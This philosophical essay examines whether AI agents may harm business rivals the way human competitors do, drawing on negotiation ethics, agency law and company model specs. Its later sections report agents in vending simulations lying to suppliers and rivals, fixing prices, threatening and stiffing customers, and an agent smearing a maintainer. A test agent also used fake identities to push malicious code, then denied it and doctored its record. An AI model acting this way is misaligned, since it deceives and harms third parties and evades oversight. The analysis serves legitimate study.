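Answering a lie with a lie is easier to defend in a negotiation, because it may deceive only the person who lied first. Carson (1993), in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, considers someone who would sell a house for $80,000 but tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price. Carson thinks it is usually permissible to misstate your position like this if you have good reason to believe the other side is doing the same, and usually wrong if you don't.

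Suppose the buyer would pay $88,000 but insists he can't go above $80,000. If the seller replies honestly, the house will probably sell for about $80,000. If she bluffs too, they might meet in the middle at $84,000. Her bluff takes from the buyer only the $4,000 advantage he tried to gain by lying, so it is surely proportionate.

The buyer's bluff is less clearly an unjust threat. The seller has no right to $84,000, though she may have a right not to be tricked out of it. Carson also argues that such bluffs typically aren't lies, partly because negotiators don't guarantee that these statements are true. If the buyer's bluff is only an accepted move in the negotiation, the seller has nothing to defend herself against. Her permission to bluff would then come from the convention, not from anything the buyer did.

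Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, rejects self-defence as an excuse for lying in business. He argues that lying in negotiations is unnecessary and usually bad for the liar. If he is right, lying back fails the necessity test, because the seller could instead decline to name her lowest price, look for another buyer, or refuse to sell for $80,000. Reilly (2009), in *Lying in Negotiation and the Art of Defensive Self-Help*, likewise bases advice for dealing with liars on what information people exchange or withhold.

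The seller's suspicion of the buyer also has to be correct. In an experiment Sherwood cites, 96 business students played a manufacturer whose supplier asked how long a contract was likely to last. Of these students, 55 percent lied, 43 percent concealed the truth without lying, and 2 percent told the truth. A supplier who assumed the manufacturer was lying would have been wrong almost half the time. Anyone who lies because of a reasonable but mistaken suspicion is in the same position as the frightened resident who attacks an innocent twin.

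Such suspicions can also be self-fulfilling. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, blame much of the undesirable deception in negotiations on defensive behaviour. If both sides follow Carson's rule and each has reason to expect the other to bluff, both may bluff, even though each would have been honest with someone she trusted.

Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, defends lies about one's lowest price without relying on self-defence or consent. He argues that negotiators in a fair setting take on the risk of such lies, so a negotiator may tell one even if the other side has not lied first. In an earlier exchange, Strudler asked where defensive reasoning would stop. Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, complained that he had made them sound as if they would cheer on software entrepreneurs who beat each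 other up for trade secrets. Proportionality and necessity rule out such violence, whether or not bluffing is permissible.

### Stealing secrets in defence

Some people have defended the nonviolent theft of secrets in similar terms. Bellaby quotes former CIA director Stansfield Turner, who argued that if Americans are willing to steal military secrets for national security, they should be willing to steal economic ones too.

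Cécile Fabre (2023) accepts a much narrower version of this argument. In *Reply to Critics*, she says that economic espionage, by which she means acquiring secrets from private businesses, is justified only to protect people's fundamental rights to the freedoms and resources they need for a flourishing life. In her example, Blue has unjustly attacked Green, and Green is losing the war partly because its firms can't compete with those that supply Blue's weapons and computer systems. Green may steal the suppliers' secrets and exploit their research, but it may not spy just to give its own companies an advantage over foreign competitors.

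By this standard, A's owner may not have someone read B's emails to save $30,000 in profit. But suppose B's owner were selling heaters that she knew could set houses on fire, and only her private test records could prove it. Copying the records might then be justified if the authorities refused to act.

Bellaby objects that the harm from economic espionage is hard to confine to people who are liable to it. A firm that loses business may dismiss workers, stop paying suppliers and ruin investors. Those people may then spend less, which damages other firms. Even if the original target was liable, most of these people have done nothing to lose their rights.

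Fabre agrees that spying for commercial advantage is wrong, and she sees the force of his example in which Green uses stolen information to stop Blue from buying oil that its civilians need. But she replies that Green could instead use what it learns to build better weapons, without attacking Blue's infrastructure. She would reject even this if it did disproportionate harm to innocent people, but she would also reject military espionage that did as much harm.

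Bellaby's objection can't rest on the spread of economic harm alone, because permissible competition spreads it too. When A cut its prices, B's sales assistant also lost her job. A's owner could defend the price cut by citing the benefits of letting shops undercut each other, but a spy has no similar general permission. If A's owner steals B's secrets and the assistant loses her job as a result, he needs a justification for harming her as well as one for harming B's owner.

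## Whether the permission passes to an AI agent

A's owner told an AI agent to raise profits, and the agent chose the lower prices and placed the adverts. People who act for others often claim more freedom than they would have when acting for themselves. A salesman who would never mislead a friend may feel he owes it to his employer to mislead a customer. If working for someone adds permissions, A's agent might be permitted to do things to B that A's owner would not be permitted to do.

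### Badland and Roland

Applbaum examines this idea with two invented societies. In Badland, people pursue their own advantage and harm or deceive anyone in their way unless a penalty deters them. Avarice persuades Bully to buy a worthless painting, Bully leaves toxic waste beside Cutthroat's garden, and Cutthroat won't repay Avarice's loan.

People in neighboring Roland have the same motives as those in Badland, but each appoints a trustee and serves as someone else's. Comity sells Arista's worthless painting to Bono because she thinks she has a duty to get Arista the best price. Arista lobbies for a law that would let Bono get rid of his poisons despite the risk to Comity's health. Bono manipulates the courts to free Comity from her debt to Arista. People suffer exactly the same harms as in Badland, but the Rolanders are proud of their virtue because they do their duty to their clients.

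Applbaum asks how a professional can be obliged to do for a client what would be wrong to do for herself, and calls this the problem of hired hands. The professional's promise to the client can't create the obligation, because a promise to wrong someone, such as a contract killer's, has no moral force. Saying that Comity was "fulfilling professional responsibilities" and not deceiving anyone doesn't help either, because Bono still has a worthless painting.

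Another reply is that the role, not the person occupying it, performed the act. This sounds more plausible for software, since perhaps no person chose the particular advert or price. But Applbaum's comment on people who attribute their own tactics to the market, "Invisible hands don't violate people—people violate people," applies here too. A's owner switched the agent on and gave it a goal, and a company trained the model behind it.

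A's owner might also say that if his agent doesn't post fake reviews, B's will. Applbaum separates this from the stronger claim that someone else would do even worse, which might justify something but is usually false. The owner's claim may well be true, but it justifies very little. Customers who read A's fake reviews are no better off just because B's agent would have written some too.

### What an instruction adds

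The instruction from A's owner entitles the agent to change A's prices, which it was not entitled to do before. The owner was free to change them, and he let the agent use that freedom on his behalf. The instruction also gives the agent a reason to work for A rather than B, as A's accountant has.

But the owner can't pass on a permission he doesn't have. He isn't permitted to empty B's stockroom, so telling an agent to do it doesn't make it permissible. B's owner has the same claims against force and fraud whether he, an employee or a program acts against her.

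The prerogative to favour one's own interests would be harder to pass on. An agent with no stake in A's profits can hardly cite its own interests, so it would have to rely on its principal's. The price cut doesn't depend on that prerogative, because B's owner had no right against the loss. If it did, one would need to explain why a hired agent may share the prerogative.

The agent may also have information that the owner lacks. Suppose he believes that his blankets are wool and tells the agent to advertise them as wool, but the supplier's certificate in A's files lists polyester. He would have had an excuse if he had placed the advert himself, but his mistake doesn't give him permission to deceive customers, so he has no such permission to pass to the agent. An agent that has processed the certificate should stop and tell him.

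An instruction can also take a permission away. Buck financed a barber shop to ruin the town's barber, but the people who cut hair there presumably wanted the wages. If Buck's spite wronged the barber, employing people with ordinary motives didn't change that. Similarly, an agent told to "raise profits" might set the same prices as one told to "ruin B, whatever it costs", but only the owner who gave the first instruction has a decent reason for wanting those prices.

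A's agent may cut prices and advertise the cut because A's owner could have done both, provided nothing else about the case changes when software does the competing. Whether anything else changes depends on why the owner had the permission.

### If losing violates no right

On the view that competitive losses violate no right, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI agent competes. B's owner had no right to her customers, so winning them takes nothing that belongs to her. For Ripstein, A's prices are among A's means, even when an AI agent changes them.

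The limits stay the same too, although an agent can reach them more easily. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations for a fee. If nobody turns up, the restaurant loses an evening's trade at that table. Suppose a rival restaurant's agent booked the tables just to keep them empty. The agent would only have filled in some forms, but it would have tied up the first restaurant's property for a purpose that restaurant never chose. Ripstein could object to this without changing his theory.

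### Whether customers still benefit

The question is less simple if the harm is permitted because of the benefits of competition. The permission then covers a practice, such as undercutting, and people could have good evidence that the practice produced those benefits among human shopkeepers without knowing whether it does so among AI agents.

One reason to doubt that the permission passes to an AI agent is that agents can match each other's prices so quickly. Suppose two shops, A and B, each earn $300 a day while both charge a high price. If A undercuts B, A earns $500 a day until B matches the cut, and after that each earns $200. If B's owner takes 30 days to notice, A gains $6,000 before it starts losing $100 a day, so a cut may be tempting. If both shops use agents that match any cut within a minute, A gains only about 14 cents before the losses start. Neither agent then has much reason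 to cut, and prices can stay high without any agreement between the shops. American antitrust law generally forbids agreements to keep prices high, but not separate decisions to do so.

In practice, a shop might still cut its prices because its costs have fallen or because doing so would attract new customers, and a newcomer might undercut both shops. But if agents do settle on high prices, the customers are the ones harmed. B's owner profits from the arrangement, so it does her no harm that would need permission. A price cut would still give customers what competition is supposed to give them, so the permission to undercut still holds. It wouldn't cover an agent that slashed prices whenever B's owner lowered hers and restored them once she gave in, because that tactic is meant to stop people from competing.

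AI agents can also charge each customer a different price. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites an experiment in which one firm's personalised prices raised expected profit by 19 percent compared with the best single price. More than 60 percent of customers paid less, but customers as a group lost 23 percent of their surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. Customers might do better if two firms both personalised their prices, since each could offer discounts to attract the other's customers.

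Personalised prices would also make it cheaper to drive out a rival. Suppose A sells 1,000 items a week to regular customers. If A cuts every price by $2 to attract B's customers, it gives up $2,000 a week on sales it would have made anyway. An agent that can recognise B's customers could offer the discount only to them, so A would give up nothing on its regular sales. A could keep the discounts going much longer, then end them once B had closed. Fewer people would benefit from this than from an ordinary price cut, so the case for permitting it is weaker.

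Customers may have agents too, and Xie shows that two agents can then follow the same rule of fairness and still fail to make a deal. Suppose both have instructions to split the gains equally on an item that costs the seller $40. The seller's agent estimates that the item is worth $100 to the buyer, and asks $70. The buyer's agent, which has different information, estimates $80 and will pay at most $60. They don't trade, although by either estimate both sides would gain from a sale at $65. Because the agents' estimates differ, evidence about the item's value might help, but proof that the seller's agent was honestly following its rule wouldn't.

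Applbaum distinguishes two pictures of how competition produces good results. In one, there are so many competitors that no individual makes much difference. In the other, two opponents balance each other, and the result suffers if either slackens. Trials are closer to the second picture, so it is a problem for the courts when someone has to face AI-drafted claims without similar help. A town with two shops falls in between. If B can't respond to A's agent, customers may enjoy low prices until B closes, but after that nothing holds A's prices down.

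### What B's owner agreed to

Suppose B's owner opened her shop ten years before anyone could hire an AI agent. If A may take her customers because she consented to competition, it is hard to see how that consent could cover a competitor she had never heard of. But she never agreed to online advertising either, and nobody in Wolff's copying business agreed to the printing press. The example is better evidence that the permission doesn't rest on consent than that A must switch the agent off.

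In some contests, using a machine breaks the terms. A chess player who secretly consults a computer cheats her opponent, even if all her moves are legal, because the game is supposed to test the players. But markets exist to allocate goods, as Suttle observed, so an owner who lets software set prices isn't faking a skill the market was meant to measure.

A better test, based on fair play, is whether B's owner could use the same means. If she could hire a similar agent for $100 a month, A asks her to accept only what A would have to accept from her. Tosi's basketball game could be fair between a rich school and a poor one, but not if one team had a smaller rim. So A may buy a better agent than B can afford, but paying the only supplier not to serve anyone else in town would be much more like giving one team a smaller rim.

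A's owner has the duties of fair play because he benefits from other people's restraint. He can't meet those duties by acting scrupulously himself while letting his agent lie.

### What agency law says about outsiders

Agency law has long governed people who act for others. Riedl and Desai compare it with computer science. Computer scientists normally consider only an agent and whoever sets its goals, but agency law also covers the third party with whom the agent deals.

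Suppose A's agent orders 100 blankets from a supplier. If the agent discloses that it is buying for A and has authority to do so, the contract is between A and the supplier, who can check whether A is likely to pay. If a human agent hid that she was buying for someone else, the supplier could hold her to the contract personally.

The supplier may also rely on the authority an agent appears to have. If A gives its agent the title of head of purchasing, A may have to honour a large order even if it had privately set a limit of $1,000. An agent who exceeds her authority must compensate the supplier for any resulting loss. Without such rules, a principal could disown any bargain that turned out badly, and few people would deal with agents.

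Agents also owe their principals loyalty, but Riedl and Desai stress that a principal's authority never overrides the law. They think developers should train AI agents to be loyal within the law and to disclose whom they represent. This loyalty leaves little room for an agent's own scruples. For example, they consider it disloyal if a user asks for a record player under $500 and the agent chooses the more expensive of two identical ones because that one's seller opposes animal cruelty.

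These rules are less useful to B's owner, because she never deals with A's agent. She relies instead on the general law of fraud, defamation and unfair competition. A human agent who commits fraud is usually liable even if the principal ordered it, and so is the principal. This is consistent with Applbaum's view that orders don't excuse the person who carries them out. But a program has no money and can't go to prison, so holding it liable would achieve nothing.

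The people behind the agent may be liable. Suppose A's owner tells a reputable agent to raise profits, and an unforeseeable error makes it swamp B's website with fake orders. He is much like the careful driver whose car skids. He wasn't reckless, but he chose, for his own benefit, to run something with a small chance of harming others. On Jeff McMahan's account, this makes him liable to bear the cost of stopping it, so B's owner may block A's traffic even if A loses some honest sales.

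She may have trouble finding out whose agent it is. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a story set in 2030 in which someone lets an agent speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and calls on other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as a version of Claude had approved the connection, but nobody admits to owning that agent.

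They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and its agents could act for it only with a secure digital certificate. If the agent that swamped B's website had needed such a certificate, B's owner would know whom to sue. The company would also need enough money to pay her, a familiar problem with ordinary companies.

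Outsiders may now have little recourse. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. They found that 37 clearly provided for monitoring what an agent does, but only 2 gave a clear way to recover from its mistakes, and only 1 gave a clear way to contest what it did. They chose unusually detailed documents, and firms may have controls that they don't publish. But a complete record of what a firm's agent did to B protects her less than it protects the firm if she can't see or challenge it.

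### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The companies that train the models also set limits on what agents do for their principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants Claude models to behave. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that the models don't always live up to it and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

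Claude's principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Other people and other AI agents are "non-principals". Claude should treat their instructions as information, not orders, but should still care about the wellbeing of the people among them. In a negotiation, one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. Anthropic also says that a good professional refuses to harm or deceive third parties for a principal, so it rejects the morality of Roland.

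Anthropic does give instructions some weight, holding Claude to a higher standard when it acts unprompted than when someone has told it to act. It compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on her own initiative with one who does so because the client asked, and considers the first more culpable. The example works because the client, who loses the money, has agreed to the risk. B's owner has given A's agent no instructions, so A's instructions can't excuse a wrong against her in the same way.

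Anthropic wants Claude to do what is most beneficial when a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, and compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want without breaking the safety codes that protect others. The comparison suggests that Claude can compete within the rules without weighing a rival's losses, since a contractor follows the codes and doesn't ask whether each new hotel will ruin the one next door. This is more sensible than taking the first half of the guidance literally, which would make Claude bad at running a shop. It would have to weigh B's losses before every price cut, and leave prices alone whenever B stood to lose more than A and the customers gained.

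The constitution doesn't explain why competitors may harm each other. In a passage about people who seek too much power, Anthropic accepts that ordinary economic life involves seeking advantage, and contrasts processes widely recognised as fair with fraud, coercion and deception. Mill drew nearly the same distinction. Both the no-right view and the licence can explain it, so the text doesn't favour either, and the text doesn't rely on rivals having consented.

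Hostile conduct only slightly changes what Claude owes other AI agents. Claude should be courteous to them if they are courteous, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn out to be adversarial. Most people think they may withdraw courtesy and trust from someone who behaves badly, whether or not that person has lost any rights. Anthropic wants Claude almost never to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and doesn't say that Claude may lie to those who lie.

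This could cost a principal money, as honesty would have cost the house seller about $4,000 when the buyer bluffed. In her place, Claude could refuse to name the lowest price, which might work just as well. It is less clear whether Claude could misstate the price, because Anthropic exempts statements that both sides know are not sincere, such as lines in a role play. Carson would say that bluffs between experienced negotiators are close to that, but a first-time buyer might not understand them that way.

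Lawyers have more freedom, because the American Bar Association's rules usually don't treat a claim about the lowest settlement a client will accept as a statement of fact, so a lawyer may bluff about it. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic has been asking law firms how an agent can be loyal to its client without disregarding the other side. Lawyers know a great deal about this, but if Claude adopted all their habits, it would be less honest than its constitution requires.

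### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including harm minimisation, honesty and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A's prices affect B's owner, and her loss was foreseeable.

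The Spec gives her less protection than this suggests. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within whatever limits the developers set. B's owner has no place in this chain of command, so she has to rely on rules that A's owner can't change. Breaking the law is outside his control, but he has more say over side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects used to be one that users couldn't override, and now they can. (He reports an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference.)

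Mowshowitz also mentions a new rule that a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Under this rule, an agent that may not break into B's systems also may not start a second agent to do it. This directly addresses the hired-hand problem in cases where the agent does the hiring.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's models follow the chain of command and don't pursue the benefit of humanity on their own account. In this they resemble Nagel's boxers, who can leave the value of the match to its organisers. But the approach also fits the view that B's owner never had a right to complain, so it doesn't show which view OpenAI holds. The reference to social and professional norms is closer to an appeal to the rules of the game, and it has the weakness that Applbaum found in such appeals. If a trade tolerates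 misleading labels, its norms are a poor guide to what an agent may do, although OpenAI's separate commitment to honesty should help.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats hostile outsiders mainly as a danger to the user. An earlier version (2025) gives the example of a model following malicious instructions hidden in a website, and the current version lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. A model that ignores such instructions does not harm the person who planted them, so no theory of liability is needed to justify ignoring them. Nor does ignoring them give the model permission to retaliate.

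An agent may even have less permission than its principal. A's owner might be justified in disabling the false adverts of a rival whom no court can reach, but an agent under either company's rules would probably refuse. The refusal is defensible, even if it is unfair to A in this case, because the same model works for thousands of shops. Many of their owners would say that a rival had cheated first, and the model usually can't check which of them are right.

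## How AI agents have treated rivals in tests and in use

Anthropic and OpenAI have written down how they want their models to behave, but most of the evidence about how agents treat competitors comes from simulated vending machine businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged solely on its bank balance at the end of the year.

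In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. This is close to the case of the two shops, except that no real owner loses a livelihood. We can still classify each move by what it would be if the shops and customers were real. It might be an ordinary competitive harm, like A's price cut, or a competition wrong, which a rival suffers by losing out to illegitimate tactics. It might also harm someone who was never a rival, and the permission to compete doesn't apply to that harm.

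### Hard bargains and dirty tricks

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a machine that charges more than its rivals quickly loses customers. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. It lost to GPT-5.5 and to an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. Competitors that took its customers by charging less harmed it only through ordinary competition.

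Some conduct only sounds ruthless. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 competed against Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Inc. reports that when GPT-5.2 ran out of stock and asked to buy some, Opus 4.6 raised its prices to exploit the shortage. The mark-up on Kit Kats was 75 percent, according to Radio Royal's *Claude Opus 4.6*. But GPT-5.2 had no right to that stock at any price, and Opus 4.6 could have refused to sell. Selling at the higher price left GPT-5.2 no worse off than a refusal would have, so it is doubtful that the mark-up harmed it.

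In the same test, Opus 4.6 kept its own cheap suppliers secret and misled its rivals into using more expensive ones. A shop may keep its suppliers secret, but this lie made the rivals pay more for their stock and did nothing for customers. On Cornell's account, the lie was a competition wrong. It is an easy case, since most people would say that the rivals also had an ordinary right not to be deceived. More recently, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals as well as its suppliers.

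Broken truces are harder to classify. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 of them across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. If a truce was a promise to keep prices up, then breaking it gave customers cheaper drinks, and a promise to overcharge people, like a promise to kill someone for money, has little or no moral force. A rival that lost sales this way can't complain about the lower prices, but it may have a complaint about being tricked if Opus 5 agreed to the truce only to keep the rival's prices high while it cut its own.

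Opus 4.8 also made threats, warning a competitor called Eastport that Eastport would "bleed out first" in a price war if it didn't put its prices back up. The permission to undercut a rival doesn't cover price cuts meant to punish it for charging less. If Opus 4.8 had carried out the threat and Eastport had lost money, that would have been a competition wrong, even though each price might have looked like a bargain.

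Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes reasoning in which Claude Fable 5 planned to profit by selling stock to a competitor while making it dependent on that supply, so that the model could dictate the competitor's prices. Selling stock to a competitor helps it and its customers. But using its dependence to control its prices would take away a choice that Ripstein and Dworkin both think belongs to the competitor, and would give customers worse prices.

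### Agreements to keep prices high

Price-fixing is the best-documented misconduct in the Arena, and it mainly harms customers rather than competitors. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor to say that it and GPT-5.2 were charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, and invited the competitor to do the same. Everyone who joins such an agreement hopes to profit from it, and a competitor that stays out can profit even more by charging slightly less. The customers who pay the higher prices aren't competing with anybody, so no account of what rivals may do to each other can justify the agreement.

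The models differ greatly in how readily they collude. In May 2026, Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models, though in one run it agreed to a deal and raised its core drink prices by about 34 percent. In June, Fable 5 played five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted them, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote about coordination more than twice as often, even allowing for the fact that it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so greater sociability may not fully explain the difference.

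Opus 5 then proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, played four games in September, in which it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Its opponents, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, didn't collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

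Agents can also keep prices high without an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested pricing agents based on language models in simulated markets with only a few sellers. Although nobody had told them to collude, the agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, partly because they were wary of starting a price war. Small, seemingly innocent changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far prices rose.

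*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why this result attracted attention. Older pricing programs, which learned by trial and error, could also end up charging high prices, but they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. A language model is ready to use and takes instructions in plain English. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a similar pattern in which agents that chose how much of several products to sell, rather than what to charge, divided the market between them.

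These experiments add to the Arena results because an agent that never sends an incriminating email may still leave customers paying more. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are therefore good evidence that it avoids explicit cartels, but weaker evidence that several copies of it would charge competitive prices. The victims are again the customers, not the other sellers.

### Suppliers, customers and voters

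Opus 5.5 gave up price-fixing, but it still lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. In one run without competitors, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged.

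Opus 5.5 went further than the bluffing house seller in Carson's example, who misstated only her own lowest price. It invented facts about what somebody else was charging, and a supplier has more reason to rely on such claims. This also plainly violates Anthropic's constitution for Claude, since Anthropic wants Claude almost never to lie to anyone it deals with.

A supplier isn't a rival, so the wrong to it is of the third kind. But in the Arena, the same lie could wrong rivals too. An agent whose lie got it 35 cents off each can could undercut an honest competitor that was paying its supplier full price. The competitor would lose sales because of a deception aimed at someone else, which is the complaint POM made about Coca-Cola's juice label.

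GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. This makes its three wins harder to judge. If its lower costs came partly from such methods, then some of what Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost to it was more than ordinary competitive harm. (They were lying to their suppliers as well, so neither had much standing to protest.)

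Customers fared badly too. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded its customers a total of $8.54 over six games in the Arena. GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. At one point Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by not answering customers' emails, since it saw no clear penalty. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the single-player test, averaging $15,515, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. So even someone who thinks cheating is excusable when a business needs it to survive can't excuse it here.

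*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined how models might learn these habits from competition. El and Zou optimised language models for success with simulated audiences, then measured what else changed. When the models sold products, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share came with 22.3 percent more disinformation and 12.5 percent more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5 percent and disinformation almost tripled.

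Disinformation in an election wrongs voters and the opponent much as deceptive marketing wrongs customers and competitors. But a candidate can lose to populist rhetoric that contains nothing false, so that part of the result may be unattractive without wronging anyone. The percentages are also relative increases, so they don't measure how common the deception was. If 10 in 100 sales pitches were deceptive at the start, a 14.0 percent rise would bring the number to between 11 and 12.

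El and Zou found that the misbehaviour appeared even when they told the models to stay truthful, so A's owner may not solve the problem by adding "be honest" to the instruction to raise profits. TechRepublic cites a more encouraging test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which telling models not to coerce anyone reduced their worst behaviour. Such instructions can help without solving the problem, particularly if training has rewarded the model for winning in ways the instruction forbids.

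### Two maintainers

People who want to change open-source software must persuade its maintainers, who are often volunteers, to accept their code. In 2026, AI agents turned against two maintainers.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. According to Willison (2026), an AI agent's account submitted a minor performance improvement in February, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had researched his background and attacked his character. The post claimed he had rejected the code only because it came from an AI agent, and accused him of "gatekeeping".

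Shambaugh stood between the agent and something it was trying to get, as B's owner stands between A and an extra $60,000, but the two were not competing for anything. The agent had no right to have its code accepted, so Shambaugh did not threaten it with anything unjust and was not liable to any harm. The agent was free to criticise his decision, and a post arguing that good code should be welcome from anybody would have wronged no one. But the permission to compete can't excuse digging into a volunteer's past to attack his character.

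It is less certain who did this to him. Shambaugh believed that the agent had acted on its own, and Willison thought it was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical. It refers to an "alleged AI agent" and points out that much of the striking behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people pretending to be agents. Shambaugh was wronged either way, but if somebody ordered the post, the case is better evidence about that person than about the model.

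The other case is better documented. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which AISI set seven models a cybersecurity challenge. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which must therefore account for the other nine runs. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 of the 122 runs.

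In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes one that posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The Record reports that the agent also posted endorsements from fake accounts and sent emails under made-up names. When another user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent denied wrongdoing, replaced the code with a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an honest mistake. A maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

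The maintainers had even less to do with the agent's goal than Shambaugh did. They weren't taking part in the challenge and didn't know it existed. The agent tried to use their project, and their trust in other contributors, as a means to its own end. Ripstein counts this kind of interference as a wrong whether or not it succeeds. McMahan would say that the maintainer who rejected the code was defending himself and his users against an unjust threat.

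AISI urges caution about the result. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. But in other runs it behaved this way even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone or specifically prohibited it from doing so.

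### Knowing the line and keeping to it

Several of these agents could distinguish competing from cheating, at least in words. Early in one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, but then moved towards doing it.

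According to AISI, when someone publicly challenged Mythos 5's code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It would have had little reason to do either if it had expected the maintainers to approve of its methods, which suggests that it too could tell it was breaking the rules. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a poor explanation for what these agents did, so it does little to excuse them.

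The limits that Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 do respect also don't match the distinction between beating someone and wronging them. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but would not commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence, not how much harm it would do. Alternatively, its training may have dealt with fraud more thoroughly than with price agreements. Opus 5.5 refuses to collude against customers, but lies to suppliers and denies customers their refunds.

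Motives also differ between models. Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it usually did so because it feared punishment within the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Both models would charge a customer the same fair price as long as someone enforced the rules. Nobody enforced them in Opus 5's test, where every complaint to management got the same automatic reply and no action followed.

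### What a simulation can't settle

Tests can't easily show how an agent would treat real people if the agent has worked out that the people in the test are simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation anyway, and it was right that no customer would be poorer. Misconduct of this kind may therefore overstate how badly the same model would behave in a real shop.

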